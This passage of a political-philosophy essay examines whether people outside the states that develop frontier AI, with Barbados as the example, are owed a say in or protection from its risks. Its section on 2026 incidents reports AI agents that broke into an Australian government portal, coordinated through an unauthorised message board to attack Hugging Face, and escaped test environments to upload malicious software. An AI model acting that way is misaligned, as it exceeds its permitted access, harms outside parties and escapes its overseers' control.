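Stilz's other examples concern decisions that affect outsiders but belong to the people who make them. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined. If the rejected applicants could have voted on admissions, they would probably have admitted themselves, and Harvard could no longer have done its job as a university. If the Navajo Nation chooses to teach in Navajo, some English teachers will lose work and some publishers will lose sales, but Stilz thinks the choice is the Nation's alone. She sees no reason to deny political communities the protected areas of decision that individuals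 and universities have.

Warren and Stilz both value self-determination but disagree about whether including outsiders serves it. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren defends the principle by deriving its force from what people owe one another when their ability to govern their own lives depends on others. Stilz's examples are persuasive for admissions and school languages, where outsiders lose an opportunity they had no right to, but less persuasive where outsiders could lose their lives.

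On Stilz's own account, building a system that could harm everyone is not a people's internal affair. She holds that a people may not make decisions that "significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights", and that decisions with such effects across borders need regulation. She proposes international courts or oversight bodies, perhaps with a requirement for proportionate representation of non-Western states. She also thinks outsiders may require a self-governing people to join global institutions where basic justice depends on its cooperation, as with climate change and the protection of refugees. The right to self-government lets the United States decide whether its schools use AI and how it taxes AI companies, even if a foreign supplier loses money, but it doesn't cover a decision that might kill people in Bridgetown.

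A developer state might reply that a chance of harm is not yet harm. Every country puts its neighbours at some risk when it runs airports, laboratories and power stations, and no people could govern itself if any risk at all took a decision out of its hands. This is a serious reply, and it means the level of risk that does so must be above zero. The two sides then disagree about how large the risk from frontier AI is and how much is too much. The developer state can't settle this disagreement by appealing to self-government, because the dispute is over whether the decision falls within its self-government. The Barbadians govern themselves too, and a catastrophe would end their self-government.

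The appeal to self-government is weaker still while companies make the decisions. Americans have barely exercised a common political will over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains, because their government has left that choice almost entirely to the companies. Stilz extends rights of self-direction to associations, which could include companies, but she puts the same limits of justice on them.

Her second argument is about results. Suppose factories in Peru send pollution downwind into Bolivia, and the two countries vote jointly on emissions. About 30 million Peruvians, many of whom depend on the industry for jobs, would outvote 10 million Bolivians. Stilz thinks the Bolivians might do better with an international commission that represented their interests and let them contest its rulings, even if it gave them no direct influence over the decision.

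With frontier AI, by contrast, outsiders are the majority, because about four in five people live outside the United States and China. That majority would not necessarily vote for safety, because many governments care more about capacity-building. Stilz warns that a vote protects vital interests only if the voters are well informed and care about the people who stand to lose, and this general warning therefore still applies.

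All of this counts much more against votes than against a voice. Stilz deliberately defines the all-affected principle as a right to vote or to influence a decision directly in some other way. She points out that a kind monarch could consider his subjects' interests, give them advocates and hear their pleas without making his kingdom a democracy. Her commission would do several of these things for the Bolivians, and it comes close to what Mottley means by a voice. Stilz, though a critic of the principle, would therefore give a small state much of what Mottley asks for, but she would call it protection rather than democracy.

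Stilz's argument depends on results, however. If experts protected Bolivia better without hearing from any Bolivians, her argument would favour the experts. She notes that there may be a separate case for including people, because excluding them marks them as inferior, but she sets it aside and leaves open whether it applies across borders.

### What nobody may decide

Carens would first ask which options are morally permissible, and only then who should choose among them. Some economists and philosophers, for example, argue that rich countries should admit more temporary workers but give them fewer rights. Many migrants would probably agree. Carens denies that their agreement would make the bargain acceptable, because desperate people will agree to almost anything. Being given a choice does not always make people freer, as when a robber demands their money or their life.

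He finds the same problem in Nozick's story of the woman with four suitors. Nozick published it in the 1970s, when the law would not have let her marry another woman. She had full control over a choice that other people had already narrowed, and asking who should decide draws attention away from that.

The bargain over migrants has a close parallel in AI. A developer state could offer poorer countries computers and training in return for endorsing a dangerous programme. Many governments might accept, particularly if they expected the programme to go ahead anyway. The programme could still be wrong even though every affected state had had its say. On Carens's approach, a fisherman in Barbados has a claim to protection even if his government never speaks up for him, or supports the dangerous programme. *The boundaries of transnational democracy* similarly argues that including people in a decision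 could hardly ever make up for violating their basic human rights.

This is the right answer to anyone who thinks consultation could make a reckless project legitimate. But who decides still matters, because many questions would remain unsettled even in a just world. Carens grants this, and accepts that the all-affected principle would help with those questions. He finds it useful for the neglected question of who should decide where refugees settle. A refugee's whole life depends on the answer, but she has almost no say in where resettlement schemes send her.

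Much of the dispute about frontier AI is similarly open. It is presumably unjust to train a system that will probably kill everyone, and presumably permissible to train one that can't hurt anybody. The hard cases are systems that might cure diseases but carry a small, disputed chance of catastrophe. No theory of justice settles whether one in ten thousand is low enough, or whose estimate to use. Someone has to judge, and if the developer state judges alone, it sets the acceptable level of danger for people who may expect much less of the benefit. Here the claim to protection leads back to a claim to a say, because people can't know whether they are adequately protected until someone has decided what counts as adequate.

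### Erman and Furendal on who should govern AI

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, have worked through these questions for AI. They object that most writing on AI governance judges it by results, such as less bias or a lower risk of extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024, first published online in 2022), they argue that legitimacy also depends on procedure and requires at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties that legitimacy requires.

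*The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* argues that a focus on results treats governance as the task of carrying out an agenda, and so overlooks who set the agenda. It concludes that the people affected by AI should decide together what its governance is *for*. This goes well beyond Mottley's "opportunity to shape" the rules, because it also applies to earlier decisions about what the rules should achieve. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023), by the same writers and four others, allows people to have a say through open consultation or representatives, so not everyone has to take part in person.

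Erman and Furendal acknowledge that AI companies have influence through their expertise and market position, but nobody has authorised them to decide for anyone else. Voters authorise the European Parliament directly, and governments appoint the European Commission. The International Committee of the Red Cross is not a government body, but the Geneva Conventions give it a mandate to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. AI companies have no comparable authorisation. They can become more open and accountable, which may help prepare the way for democratic control, but surveying a thousand Barbadians would not give a company the authority to decide how much danger Barbados should accept.

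Their case supports Mottley's second premise less than it first seems to, because it mostly shows what would follow for AI if the premise were true. They treat governance as democratic to the extent that those affected have a direct or indirect say "on equal terms", but they don't defend this formula there against the all-subjected principle. They cite a 2014 article by Valentini for the formula, and she has since argued that being affected is not a general basis for a say.

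*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI affects everyone and that its development should therefore "arguably" be under democratic control, but that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy and what reasons there are to extend it to AI. This seems right, and it makes a practical difference. A good oversight body might be enough if democracy matters because it protects people's interests, but even excellent protection would fall short if democracy matters because people are equals and nobody should simply be managed by others.

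*Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026) calls for inclusive structures through which those affected by AI can influence its regulation, and argues that effective and legitimate governance needs robust law as well as voluntary standards. Such law would narrow the dispute between the all-affected and all-subjected principles. If governments wrote a treaty on frontier AI that bound every state, including Barbados, then Barbados would have a claim to a say in it under both.

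### What outsiders can claim under each principle

The table covers a state whose people could suffer serious harm from frontier AI but are not bound by the developer state's AI laws.

| Principle or view | Does the state have a claim? | A claim to what? |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle, for serious effects | Yes | A say before the decision |
| All-subjected principle | Only over rules that reach its people, such as laws applied abroad or a treaty | A say in those rules |
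| Contribution | Only if its people supply something, such as minerals, data or labour | A say over the terms, or a share of the returns |
| Valentini's case-by-case view | Usually | Consideration of its people's interests, and a say where that is workable and serves the values at stake |
| Stilz on self-determination | Yes, if the decision threatens serious harm | Protection through courts or oversight bodies, with a chance to contest decisions |
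| Carens on justice | Yes | Protection, whoever decides, and possibly a say in what justice leaves open |

Compensation is a fallback for when protection fails, and it is no use after a catastrophe. The claim to protection has the broadest support, since even people who reject the all-affected principle can accept it. Mottley could therefore base her second premise on a weaker claim, that people whom a decision seriously endangers are entitled to protection from it, and to a say in how much danger is acceptable where justice doesn't settle that question.

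## Exposure to catastrophic risk as a way of being affected

Mottley's first premise is that frontier AI endangers Barbadians. They have to show this whether they claim a say over the technology or only protection from it. No AI catastrophe has happened, and perhaps none ever will. In that case, a sceptic could say that the technology never affected most Barbadians in the way that matters, just as a lorry doesn't affect a pedestrian it narrowly misses.

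The sceptic is largely right about harm. The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari argues in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* that a risk is harmful in itself only in a narrow range of cases. Philosophers often discuss a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun doesn't fire, and the friend never finds out. The friend is no worse off, but still has a complaint against the man.

A claim to take part in a decision has to be assessed before the outcome is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge that a single, very heavy load has to cross, with a 50% chance that it will fall unless somebody reinforces it. If nobody does and the bridge holds, the decision not to reinforce it was acceptable under a theory that judges decisions only by their actual outcomes. That seems wrong, and the theory couldn't have helped a driver decide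 beforehand whether to object.

Before a decision, the options differ only in the prospects they give people. Arrhenius counts a person as affected if the options would leave her better or worse off, and this criterion extends easily to options that would improve or worsen her prospects. A person exposed to a danger then meets even Goodin's narrower test of being "probably affected", because her exposure can be certain even when the harm is unlikely.

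Exposure to risk is therefore a way of being affected, but this leaves open how much risk is serious and why a person at risk should have a say. Writers on the ethics of risk give four main answers, based on expected harm, rights, consent and domination.

### Expected harm

The expected harm of a danger is its probability multiplied by its severity. Risk analysts have used "risk" in this sense since an influential 1975 American study of reactor safety.

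Assume, purely for illustration, that frontier AI brings a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of all people and strike everywhere equally. Each person's risk of dying in it is then 1 in 10,000 each year, or about 1 in 200 over 50 years.

| Assumed figures | State of 280,000 people | State of 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk per person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
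| Expected deaths per year | 28 | 34,000 |
| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | 28,000 | 34 million |

The smaller state has about as many people as Barbados and the larger about as many as the United States. Their expected deaths differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but a Barbadian and an American face the same risk. The totals would matter if a state's influence should depend on its expected deaths. Whether someone is affected depends on the risk per person, so the fisherman in Barbados has as good a claim as anyone in California.

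An average of 28 deaths a year also misrepresents the smaller state's risk. In 999 years out of 1,000 nobody dies, and in the other year 28,000 people do. Judged by expected harm alone, this is no worse than 28 separate drownings every year. By that standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody may prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, because the second option has half the expected deaths. Many people would still choose the first to avoid the larger disaster, and that doesn't seem unreasonable. A country can recover from 28 drownings, but it may not recover from losing a tenth of its people in a year when every country that might have helped has lost a tenth of its own.

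Someone who favours expected harm can respond by counting more than deaths. The severity of a catastrophe would include the loss of any institutions that nobody could rebuild, and human extinction would also deprive every later generation of life. The fact that nobody would be left to compensate then matters only because it makes the total harm larger.

This approach supports Mottley's first premise quite well but offers little support for her second. An analyst in Washington could count the 28 expected deaths correctly and give them full weight without consulting any Barbadians.

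### A right not to be put at risk

People have a right not to be killed. Nozick asked how high the probability of violating such a right must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation. If any increase in the probability counted, nobody could drive near other people without violating their rights. But a fixed cut-off looks arbitrary. In the tradition Nozick was discussing, stealing even a pin violates a person's rights. Since there is no minimum size for certain harms, it would be odd to set a minimum probability for uncertain ones.

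The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that good enough reasons can override it. Putting a person at risk may be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, since drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being able to drive.

Frontier AI doesn't clearly pass Hansson's test. The fisherman imposes no comparable risk on anyone in California, so the two sides aren't exchanging risks. An AI company could fairly say that he might still gain overall if AI brought him better medicine and cheaper services. But the test requires the arrangement to be equitable and to benefit *him*. A gain for the world as a whole would not be enough if most of it went to other people.

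Irreversible harm makes the test harder to pass. A person who justifiably overrides someone's right often owes her something afterwards. Firefighters who flood a shop to save the street have done nothing wrong, and the city can pay the shopkeeper later. A global catastrophe would rule out compensating people later, so the people at risk must receive whatever they are owed beforehand, as safeguards, a share of the benefits or a say in the decision.

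Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks the puzzles come more from the idea of risk than from the idea of rights. He distinguishes risk as probability from risk as how far events would have to depart from what is normal. The second sense could help where nobody can agree on a probability. Several AI agents got out of test environments in 2026, so it would now be hard to call such an escape abnormal. A good deal more would still have to go wrong for an escape to lead to mass death.

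### Consent to a risk nobody can leave

On a stricter view, imposing a risk is acceptable only if everyone who bears it agrees. Taken literally, this would give every resident of a town a veto over every driver and lead to "a society of stalemates", in the encyclopedia's phrase. Applied to frontier AI, it would let any one of some eight billion people stop a training run.

Some philosophers ask instead what people *would* agree to if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. John Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement in which the worst position was as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their expected benefit, in which case they might well accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk for a large enough gain. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that such thought experiments help with real dangers, because not knowing who you will be is very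 different from not knowing whether a machine will fail. An AI company could also use them to work out what Barbadians would have agreed to, without asking any Barbadians.

Actual consent matters more for smaller-scale risks. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss Google's trials of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona. After one car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, his mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". The company could have asked her, and a family that hated the trials could have moved, with some difficulty. Nobody can move away from a global catastrophe. Young children and people not yet born can't give consent, and it would be no use for survivors to withdraw theirs afterward.

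Unanimous consent to frontier AI is therefore impossible, and requiring it would also rule out many things nobody objects to. But some parts of consent remain possible and still have value. A developer can tell people about a danger, let them object, and reply to them before going ahead. This is close to the kind of voice Mottley needs, and it doesn't give anyone a veto.

### Being at another's mercy

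Maheshwari and Nyholm think these approaches miss part of the Chandler residents' objection. They explain it using the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when somebody else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. Republicans call this domination. Someone enslaved by a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it.

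Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk is dominating when the safety of those who bear it depends on another party who can act at will and with impunity. Companies had moved their self-driving car trials to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents. The wrong doesn't depend on an accident. When a car missed a boy there, his family was still at the mercy of other people's decisions.

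Much of this fits frontier AI. With only a voluntary US order in place, a company can largely train what it likes, and a Barbadian can do nothing about it. The company's impunity is only partial, because courts and regulators can punish it for a small disaster, though nobody could after a large enough one.

Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that two drunk drivers speeding towards each other dominate each other while sharing the risk. On this view, the companies' engineers can be masters even though a catastrophe would kill them too. The shared risk does give the engineers a reason to be careful that a slaveholder lacks. The Barbadian's position is worse than the drivers', because he has no control over the risk.

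The idea may cover too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination comes in degrees and that other considerations often outweigh it. That seems right, but then we can't tell from domination alone which risks are serious. We still need to know roughly how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what people get in return.

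Of the four answers, domination gives the most direct reason for a say. Compensating people at risk doesn't change the risk-imposer's power over them. The two philosophers suggest giving these people a role in the decision, so that they can challenge it and hold the risk-imposer to account, though they leave open what such a process should look like. But a company could hear and answer Barbados and then do exactly as it had planned, so a voice reduces domination only if ignoring it has consequences for the company.

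### Incidents that crossed borders in 2026

Frontier AI has already affected people far from the companies that build it, though in small ways. Documents tabled in Australia's parliament give the fullest account of one case. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into another agency's statistics portal on 19 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had originally dated the breach to 18 July.

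OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, three months after the breach.

The damage was slight. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). An inquiry was to consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Australia is rich and has capable security agencies, but they hadn't noticed the intrusion before the company reported it. A poorer state would probably have depended even more on the company's honesty.

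Other incidents that year were similar. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's disclosure of that attack led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic (2026) eventually reported four incidents in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected by mistake. In the most serious case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers around the world use, and 15 outside systems installed it.

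These events are good evidence that the effects of frontier AI can cross borders, even before a company has released anything. The people affected had bought no product and signed no contract. The events are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Anthropic found that its models had stuck to the tasks it gave them and hadn't tried to hide what they did, and it thinks that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. But it admits that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

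### Unequal exposure and unequal benefits

In the worked example, a catastrophe strikes every country equally. This is true of human extinction, but a lesser catastrophe would probably kill a larger share of the population in some countries than in others. If AI helped someone spread a new disease, more of the sick would die in countries with few hospital beds. If AI brought down power and payment systems, people in countries with small food stocks would go hungry sooner.

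Poor states may therefore face a higher risk per person. If the same catastrophe killed 15% of people in a state of 280,000, each resident's yearly risk of dying in it would rise to about 1 in 6,700, and expected deaths would rise from 28 to 42 a year. The gap in computer security teams that Gill described also suggests that poor states face a higher risk. However, few countries are well prepared. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 of them and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

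Some differences may favour small or poor states. An island can close its ports to a disease for as long as its food lasts. A country whose economy relies little on AI has less to lose when the AI fails, and an attacker might choose richer targets. Nobody can say with much confidence which countries would suffer most, because that depends on the kind of catastrophe.

Mottley's premise requires that every state face a serious risk, not that all states be equally exposed. A country somewhat safer than its neighbours can still be in serious danger. If Barbados is more exposed than the United States, its claim is stronger. The premise would fail for a state only if that state were nearly immune, and it is hard to think of one, since even remote countries depend heavily on trade and communications.

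The benefits of AI are likely to be unequal too. In a statement on the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, Gill said that they "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, is more hopeful. He says in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that AI could be "a great equalizer" for many countries, but adds that developing countries fear being left behind permanently.

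The distribution of benefits matters a great deal on Hansson's test. An American programmer and a Barbadian fisherman might face the same 1 in 10,000 risk, but if the programmer gets a higher salary and new medicines while the fisherman gets little, the arrangement works to the advantage of only one of them. Greenhouse gas emissions raise a similar complaint. This complaint gives poor countries a reason to ask for a larger share of the benefits as well as more safety, so many governments' emphasis on capacity-building is more relevant to catastrophic risk than it first appears.

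### How likely is a catastrophe?

Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and many decline to give one. According to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the panel has a mandate to record disagreement as well as consensus. Yoshua Bengio, one of its co-chairs, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny could accept this, because Bengio is saying only that nobody can rule out such harm.

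Forecasters disagree widely about the risk. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, with results published in a journal in 2025, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these figures come to roughly 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600 a year, so the 1 in 1,000 assumed above lies between them. The forecasts are old for this field, since participants made them before the release of ChatGPT.

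The superforecasters' estimate is still high enough to support Mottley's argument. If there is a 1 in 3,600 chance each year that a tenth of humanity will die, each person faces a risk of about 1 in 36,000 a year. Few people would let a foreign company impose that risk on their children without even an explanation.

A real sceptic would put the yearly chance of catastrophe much lower. If it were one in a million, each person's risk would be 1 in 10 million, and the expected toll would be one death every 36 years in a state of 280,000 people and about 820 deaths a year worldwide. The worldwide toll would still justify spending money on safety. But a risk that small hardly makes a serious difference to any one person's prospects, and fairly modest benefits could override a right against it. If we knew the figure was this low, the argument from catastrophe would lose most of its force, and Barbados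 would have to base its claim to a voice on lesser harms.

We don't know that, however, and a low best guess is not enough to dismiss the danger. Someone who is 99% confident in the one-in-a-million estimate but allows a 1% chance that 1 in 1,000 is correct should put the overall risk at about 11 in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the higher estimate is correct. To dismiss the danger, she would need to be far more confident in the low estimate than anyone can reasonably be about a technology that changes every few months.

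The same reasoning can go too far, because almost any invention becomes alarming if we give enough weight to unlikely theories about it. It is persuasive for AI because many people who study or build the technology take the higher estimates seriously. Scientists rightly demand strong evidence before they accept that a danger exists, but people who must decide whether to act can't always wait for that evidence. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect delays the flight without waiting for proof. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, supports similar caution about environmental dangers.

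How much Barbados can claim on this basis depends partly on the estimated risk. If the yearly risk is near 1 in 1,000, its people have a strong claim to a voice before companies train more dangerous systems. If the risk is probably far lower, they have at least a claim to see the evidence and challenge it, because the companies that would benefit from a low estimate also hold much of the information behind it.

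## From affected people to states

The all-affected principle is about people, but Mottley's third premise assigns their claim to governments. Someone who agrees that a fisherman in Barbados should have a say because he bears the risk could still ask why his government's ambassador in Geneva should speak for him, rather than his trade union, his church or an assembly drawn by lot from the whole world.

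### Why states might speak for their people

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends states as representatives in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), although he doesn't think they matter in themselves. He starts from the equal importance of every person, and hopes that more centralised democratic institutions will eventually take over much of what states do. For now, he thinks states are by far people's most important means of holding large-scale power to account. International bodies answer to ordinary people only through their member governments. Campaign groups can help, but states keep the power to decide.

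In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), Christiano adds that a state's laws, courts and public services have developed together over a long time. A government can fit an international commitment into them, but a rule imposed by outsiders might not work. If a treaty required large data centres to admit inspectors, each government would have to pass a law, pay the inspectors and punish companies that locked them out, none of which a charity could do.

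States also have legal powers that nobody else has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* explains that international bodies get their authority from treaties, and that states must keep the treaties they make. A government can therefore commit everyone in its territory, including those who voted against it. The legal theorists Besson and Marti consider states the institutions best organised to represent their peoples.

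One criticism of Christiano supports Mottley's case. In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, David Álvarez argues that democracies favour their own citizens so strongly that they can hardly meet their duties to anyone else. Christiano agrees that rich countries have failed badly on aid and carbon emissions, but he doubts that this is inevitable, since voters sometimes care a good deal about foreigners, as many Americans who protested against the Vietnam War did. But as long as the bias exists, American officials who review a training run will think first of Americans, which is a reason for Barbados to have its own representative at the review to put Barbadians first.

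Christiano's theory supports Mottley less well in another respect. He is mainly concerned with states' consent to rules, which protects them from obligations they haven't accepted, while Mottley's complaint is about danger. If the United States and China made a treaty on AI training and Barbados refused to sign it, Barbados would have no duties under the treaty but would face the same risk as its neighbours. Christiano's case for states as spokesmen carries over to AI, but the power to withhold consent does little to protect a country like Barbados from that risk.

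### Governments that do not answer to their people

Many governments at the UN never face a free election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even in democracies, voters have only a weak influence on treaty negotiations. Its entry, which Christiano co-wrote, gives the reply that almost all states respond to their people to some degree, and that no other international institution is likely to do better soon. The entry proposes that international institutions are legitimate to the extent that highly representative states have consented to them after fair negotiation, but concedes that by this standard the present system may not be very legitimate.

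A strict version of the proposal would admit only democracies to talks on AI. That would exclude China, a developer state, and leave 1.4 billion people with nobody to speak for them. People who live under a dictatorship face the same danger as everyone else, and shutting out their government would not give them a voice.

A dictator also represents his people better on human extinction than on most issues, because he would die too. AI surveillance, by contrast, can help him at their expense. He shares less of their interest in preventing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population, since he will have the best doctors and shelter. He might accept that risk in exchange for better weapons.

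Elected governments may also misjudge what their people want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that citizens generally put safety before innovation and preferred international to national approaches. It concluded that current policy often does not match these preferences. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, says in its subtitle that policymakers are "not really listening". However, public opinion is not easy to determine. The 2026 survey found that people tend to prefer public regulation to self-regulation by companies, while *Lost in Translation* mentions earlier polling in which people wanted AI developers to do the regulating.

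Governments at the Global Dialogue put capacity-building first, and their citizens might well agree, since a country that can't run its own hospitals' computers has urgent needs. But nobody can infer their agreement from an ambassador's speech, so a government has to ask its citizens.

### Minorities and people not yet born

A government that consults its people can still overlook some of them. In Barbados's 2022 election, Mottley's party won all 30 seats in the lower house with about 69% of the vote, so nearly a third of voters backed parties that won no seats there. A government can also miss differences in exposure. Suppose a tenth of a country's people live on outlying islands with one clinic, and each has a 3 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, while everyone else's risk is 1 in 10,000. The national average is then 1.2 in 10,000, and a minister who quotes it understates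 the islanders' risk by more than half.

The islanders can reasonably ask to speak for themselves. The Arctic Council, for example, gives six Indigenous peoples' organisations a right to full consultation, though only its eight member states decide. Many organisations attended the first Global Dialogue, but attendance is not enough. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting straight after the Dialogue asked what it would take to include affected communities more than symbolically, and wanted the organisers to be more open about how they shape the agenda.

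Future generations can't speak at all. CFG, a European think tank, wrote in its submission to the Dialogue that the official themes cover what AI does to people now, but not the irreversible commitments that today's choices impose on "people who do not yet have a vote". It asked the Dialogue to commission a note on which of these choices later generations could reverse.

If humanity went extinct, future people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists has lost anything. Future people might therefore have a claim concerning a disaster whose effects they would live with, but not concerning extinction. Mottley's argument doesn't depend on settling this, because the risk of being killed is enough to give living people a claim.

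The objection that states cannot consult the unborn also applies to assemblies and charities. States regularly bind later generations through debts and treaties, which gives them a duty to consider those generations, but ministers also have to win the next election. One partial remedy is an official who argues for people not yet born. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. Such an official would have to guess what future people will want, but it seems safe to assume they will want to be able to undo our mistakes.

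### Equal states and unequal citizens

Sovereign equality is the rule of international law that states are legally equal whatever their size or power. In the General Assembly it gives each member one vote. The trouble for Mottley's argument is that it treats people very unequally, as a vote among three states would show:

| Population | Share with one vote per state | Share with votes by population |
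|---|---|---|
| 280,000 | 33.3% | 0.02% |
| 340 million | 33.3% | 19.54% |
| 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 80.45% |

With one vote per state, a citizen of the smallest state counts 5,000 times as much as a citizen of the largest. The two smaller states, with less than a fifth of the three states' combined population, could outvote the largest. But if votes follow population and a simple majority decides, the largest state decides every vote, and the state of 340 million people has no more power over the result than the state of 280,000.

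Christiano rejects one vote per state because it fails to treat individuals as equals. He also rejects one vote per person, which could destroy a small country's ability to run its own affairs. If China and Vietnam settled their joint rules by a majority of all their citizens, the Chinese could impose laws that didn't fit Vietnam's institutions. Giving Vietnamese votes enough extra weight to make the two peoples' totals equal would treat individuals unequally and threaten China's institutions instead. He therefore wants states to negotiate and consent, with bargaining power that is equal or reflects population and what each has at stake.

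The conflict is much less serious for a voice than for a vote. Giving Barbados a third of the votes reduces everyone else's influence, but hearing Barbados takes only some of their time. If its delegate points out that an emergency plan relies on hospitals her country doesn't have, the point is equally good whether she speaks for 280,000 people or a billion. Her people would make almost no difference in a count by population, so a separate hearing is a reasonable way to make sure somebody considers them as equals, though it doesn't follow that they should have a third of the votes.

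Equal hearings can also shortchange people in large states. One delegation can hardly convey the disagreements among 1.4 billion people, even if it tries.

### Macdonald's alternative to relying on states

The political theorist Terry Macdonald thinks democrats should start from the institutions that already exercise power across borders, including states, companies, charities and looser networks, and open them to the people they affect. This would give affected people more than one route to influence, and some of these routes would bypass their own governments.

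Macdonald also counts actions other than speaking and voting as influence. People strengthen or weaken institutions by obeying or evading rules and by giving or withholding money and attention. Including people can therefore mean giving them the money, security and legal rights they need to organise.

Her main example is land disputes between palm-oil companies and nearby villages. The outcome depends on the company, local and national officials, a body that sets industry standards, and an ombudsman attached to the World Bank Group's private-sector lender. No one of them is in charge. A state could help by opening its courts to foreigners, or by letting its own citizens take complaints abroad. A company could promise not to interfere with activists.

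Macdonald thinks people should seek a place in institutions that can advance their interests and where they can find allies, and these aren't always the institutions that harm them. A company's consultation with villagers often achieves little more than good publicity, because the company isn't equipped to serve most of their interests. The villagers may do better by joining others who share their aims and pressing for regulation.

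For AI, this would suggest looking well beyond the UN. People could sue a developer in its home courts, persuade hospitals and schools not to buy its models, or support its staff when they object. According to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. These options are especially valuable to people whose governments ignore them.

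They work less well against a catastrophe. Villagers can show an ombudsman the land they have lost, but the fisherman can't point to a disaster that hasn't happened. He probably isn't an important customer either. By Macdonald's test, he should look for an institution that can restrain a company before it trains a dangerous system, and mostly only governments can do that. He could appeal directly to the US Congress instead of going through his own government, but he still needs some state to act.

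Macdonald accepts that spreading influence over many institutions makes political equality harder to secure and can strengthen unjust institutions. People with lawyers and good English would probably find more ways to exert influence than fishermen would, whereas a state, at its best, counts a fisherman's vote the same as a banker's.

### Asking people directly

Before the AI summit that France held in Paris in February 2025, the platform Make.org and four partner organisations launched a large online public consultation on global AI governance. From 18 September to 4 November 2024, anyone could answer the question *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* The 11,661 participants made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes on one another's ideas, about ten votes each.

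The participants strongly favoured oversight. The group of proposals on harmonising ethics and global governance won 85% agreement. One proposal for an outright ban on AI divided them, with 44% in favour and 38% against. They were also older than the general population. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but made up 42% of the population. People who volunteer for a consultation on AI probably differ from the general population in other ways too.

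The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes a parallel consultation of more than 200 experts. The organisers drew five priorities for the summit from the two consultations, including clear thresholds for oversight and a report card on companies' commitments. No company had to follow these recommendations. The results are some evidence of what interested people wanted, but they don't give anyone authority to speak for the world.

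A citizens' assembly can avoid some of these faults. Organisers choose its members by lot, give them evidence and time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. In "We, the Internet", an earlier public discussion project, over 5,500 citizens in 77 countries considered the internet's future. The campaign group Democracy Without Borders thinks their recommendations were informed and nuanced. That is some evidence that ordinary people can handle a technical subject, though it doesn't show that governments will listen.

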